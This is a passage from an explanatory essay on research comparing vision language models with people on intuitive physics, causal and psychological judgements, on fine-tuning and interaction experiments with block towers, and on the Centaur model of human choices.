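Akata has also compared models with people on visual tasks. The main paper on this is *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. Akata and Luca Schulze Buschoff were equal first authors. According to the contribution statement, Schulze Buschoff and Eric Schulz conceived the study, and Schulze Buschoff analysed the results with input from Schulz. Akata tested the models with Schulze Buschoff, ran the experiment with people, and wrote the manuscript with both of them. Unlike in the games study, Akata did not conceive the work or analyse the results.

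The study builds on a 2017 article by Brenden Lake and colleagues, who argued that to think like people, machines would need certain abilities that appear early in childhood. These include intuitive physics (a sense of how objects behave), causal reasoning (working out what caused what) and intuitive psychology (working out what others want or intend). Schulze Buschoff, Akata and their co-authors tested five vision language models on these three abilities, using experiments that other researchers had run on people.

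### The block-tower task

In the physics experiment, the researchers showed the models 100 photographs of real towers of two to four coloured wooden blocks in front of a white cloth. They asked three questions about each photograph: what colour the background was, what colours the blocks were from top to bottom, and "Will this block tower fall?" The first two questions tested whether a model could see the picture properly. If it could, a wrong answer to the third was more likely to be a failure of physical reasoning.

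The original experiment had few human participants, so Akata repeated it with 107 people on Prolific. They judged the same 100 photographs and earned a penny for each correct answer.

The researchers scored the models' answers to the third question in two ways. They checked whether the answers were correct, and they used a regression to measure how well the answers predicted people's answers. The second score is R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers account for. The two scores can differ a lot. For example, if people usually expect a crooked but stable tower to fall, a model that is always right would disagree with them about such towers, while a good model of human judgement would make the same mistake they do.

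People were right 65.6% of the time. GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, was the only model significantly above chance (one-sided p = 0.028). Its reported odds ratio of 2.6 corresponds to about 62% correct, if it recognised stable and unstable towers equally well. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came second, but its result could more easily be luck (p = 0.078). The other three, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2, are small open models that had trouble even naming the colours of the blocks.

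In the introduction, the authors write that GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus performed "robustly above chance" in two of the three domains. This seems too strong for the towers, because with five models there is about a 13% chance that at least one would reach p = 0.028 by luck.

GPT-4V's accuracy was close to people's, but its pattern of answers was much less similar to theirs, with an R² of 0.066 compared with 0.354 for the average of all participants' answers. This comparison probably makes GPT-4V look less human than it was, because an average over 107 people predicts better than any one person's answers would.

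### Results on the other tasks

The other experiments used simple computer-generated images. In one, the models saw a stack of blocks and had to judge what would happen if a grey block were not there. In another, arrows showed the paths of two balls that collided near a gate. A third showed a blue figure pushing or pulling boxes while a red figure tried to reach a star. The table gives the model that agreed best with people on each question, and the R² for the average of people's answers.

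| Question | People | Best model | Model's R² | R² for people's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 107 | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 |
| How responsible is the grey block for the others staying up? | 41 | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Did ball B go through the gate? | 14 | Fuyu | 0.067 | 0.556 |
| Would ball B have gone through without ball A? | 13 | Fuyu | 0.185 | 0.698 |
| Was the blue figure helping or hindering? | 50 | Otter | 0.038 | 0.858 |
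| Would the red figure have succeeded alone? | 50 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.032 | 0.688 |

In a last experiment, the models were shown an astronaut's path across different kinds of terrain and had to infer which terrain was tiring to cross and which supplies the astronaut wanted. Their answers agreed only weakly with those of the 90 human participants, with an R² of at most 0.11.

The block-stack tasks again show that a model can be about as accurate as people without judging as they do. GPT-4V and Fuyu came close to human accuracy when asked how many blocks would fall. But when the researchers asked how responsible the grey block was, only GPT-4V varied its answer. Fuyu and Claude 3 Opus answered 100 every time, and Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 always answered 50.

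Some of these failures may have little to do with reasoning. Even Claude 3 Opus, the best model at counting the blocks in a stack, was off by more than one block on average. The wording of the question also mattered. The supplement to *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* reports that removing the quotation marks around "A" and "B" flipped Fuyu's rating for some of the ball images between 0 and 100. This was the question on which Fuyu had the highest R² in the table, so that figure may not mean much.

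The researchers also mostly asked for a single number, which left the models no room to reason in writing, as in the games study. When they let GPT-4V reason step by step about the astronauts, it agreed more with people about what the astronaut wanted, but its judgements about the terrain ran opposite to people's.

The authors answer "No" or, more optimistically, "Not quite" when asking whether these models think like people. That is fair for models from 2023 and early 2024. Some later models had similar trouble. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tested models including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on telling physically possible videos from impossible ones. The models struggled to beat chance, while people were right 80% of the time.

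### Fine-tuning on towers and pyramids

The authors tested the five models as their developers released them, and suggested that fine-tuning might bring such models closer to people. Most of the same group tried this in *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Akata probably had a smaller part this time. Schulze Buschoff and Konstantinos Voudouris are joint first authors and Akata is third of six, though author order is only a rough guide to contribution.

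In the first version of the paper, *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, from February 2025, the researchers used a physics simulator to make pictures of block towers and block pyramids. For a tower, a model had to say whether it would fall. For a pyramid, it had to say whether any other block would fall if the red one were not there. They fine-tuned two small versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,000 pictures with the correct answers. They then checked how far the training carried over. For models trained on towers of two to four blocks, the results were:

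- **New towers of the same height:** The models were right 68% to 83% of the time, up from about chance. People scored 62% to 71%.
- **Taller towers:** Accuracy fell as the towers grew, but stayed above that of the untrained model.
- **Photographs of real towers:** The larger model beat chance only on towers of four blocks.
- **Pyramids:** The training did not carry over.

Training on pyramids did not carry over to towers either. This is more surprising, because judging whether a pyramid would stand without its red block involves judging whether the remaining blocks are stable, as in the tower task. Models trained on a mixture of the two did well on both, so the models were able to learn both tasks.

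To compare the models with people, the researchers used Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how much two judges agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of cases by chance (49% where both are right and 9% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 79%, they have covered half the distance from 58% to 100%, so κ is 0.5. The table shows the average agreement between the larger model and individual people:

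| Training data | Simulated towers | Photographs | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small towers, correct answers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small pyramids, correct answers | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Small towers, people's answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The bottom row comes from an extra experiment in which the researchers trained the model on human judgements, one for each picture, instead of the correct answers. This doubled the model's agreement with people on simulated towers and tripled it on photographs. The model also became better at judging which real towers would fall, even though more than a third of the answers it had learned from were wrong. Perhaps people rely on cues that look the same in a photograph, such as how far a tower leans, while training on the correct answers also teaches the model to use details of the simulated images. The paper does not test this explanation.

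The paper's main conclusion, that fine-tuning does not generalise robustly to images that look different, seems slightly too pessimistic given this result. Training on human answers generalised to photographs to some extent, as did training on a mixture of towers and pyramids. Training on only one task did not generalise to the other.

The results also provide little evidence about fine-tuning in general. The researchers tested two small models, mostly on one narrow task at a time, and trained only small added layers, leaving the original weights fixed. In the abstract of the final version, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues limited the claim to "task-specific fine-tuning", which their evidence supports better. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the tasks, since training on one visual task can help with some others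 and interfere with the rest.

### Learning from interaction

Children learn about physics partly by playing with objects, so several of the same researchers, without Akata, tried letting models learn by trial and error. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed a newer model, Qwen3-VL, a tower with one block out of place. The model replied with a number that moved the block left or right, and its reward was higher the closer the block came to the best position. For comparison, they trained a copy of the model on examples of the best move.

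Both methods worked almost perfectly on the trained task, with average rewards of about 20 out of 20, but neither carried over reliably to similar tasks. After learning to centre a block on top of a tower, both models scored around zero when the block started on the floor beside the tower, although they still only had to move it sideways by the right amount.

Interaction may have helped in one case, when the researchers asked models that had learned to move the top block whether a tower was stable. According to the paper's tables, the model that had learned by interaction was right 79% of the time and the other 62%. The paper's text gives 62% for both, which looks like a copying error. On photographs of real towers the difference was much smaller (57% against 53%, on only 100 pictures), so it is weak evidence for a better grasp of physics.

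The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. Even before fine-tuning, they could tell from Qwen3-VL's activity whether a tower was stable, although the model often answered wrongly. This resembles GPT-4's failure to act on its correct predictions in the Battle of the Sexes. However, the researchers point out that a few pixels along the middle of each picture are enough to separate stable towers from unstable ones. The information they found in the model may therefore concern those pixels rather than physics.

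The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, and in most tests the models made a single move without seeing its result. The models might learn more from longer interaction. None of the papers on block towers covers the largest commercial models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what those models can do.

### Centaur

Centaur is also a fine-tuned model, but its training data were far more varied. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict what people chose in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, about 60,000 people and more than ten million choices. *Nature* published the paper in July 2025.

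Akata is second of 40 authors because the 38 names between Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz are in alphabetical order, so the position doesn't indicate a leading role. In *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, Helmholtz Munich credits the dataset to a team led by Binz. The clearest link to Akata's own research is in the tests on experiments outside the training data. One of them used economic games, and the paper cites the repeated-games study for it.

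In the main test, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data the researchers had held back. It assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for existing psychological models. These figures are converted from the paper's average log-likelihoods. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

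Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than plain Llama did, although the researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. The models trained on block towers did not show this kind of transfer to a new type of task. Centaur's more varied training data may explain the difference, but it is also ten times larger than the bigger of those models and works only with text.

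Critics object less to these predictions than to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is only a model of behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. The paper adds that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that do not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that two systems can produce the same answers when only one of them is thinking.

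The criticism seems right about Centaur itself, because good predictions do not show that the model reaches them the way a person would. Similarly, GPT-4V's near-human accuracy on the towers did not mean that it judged them as people do. Binz and colleagues partly anticipated the objection, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

They also gave an example of how that might work, using an experiment in which people chose between two products based on expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model did not, and used these to improve the simpler model. The improved model predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur and explained them with a rule that psychologists can test: people weigh the number of good ratings against the opinion of the most reliable expert.
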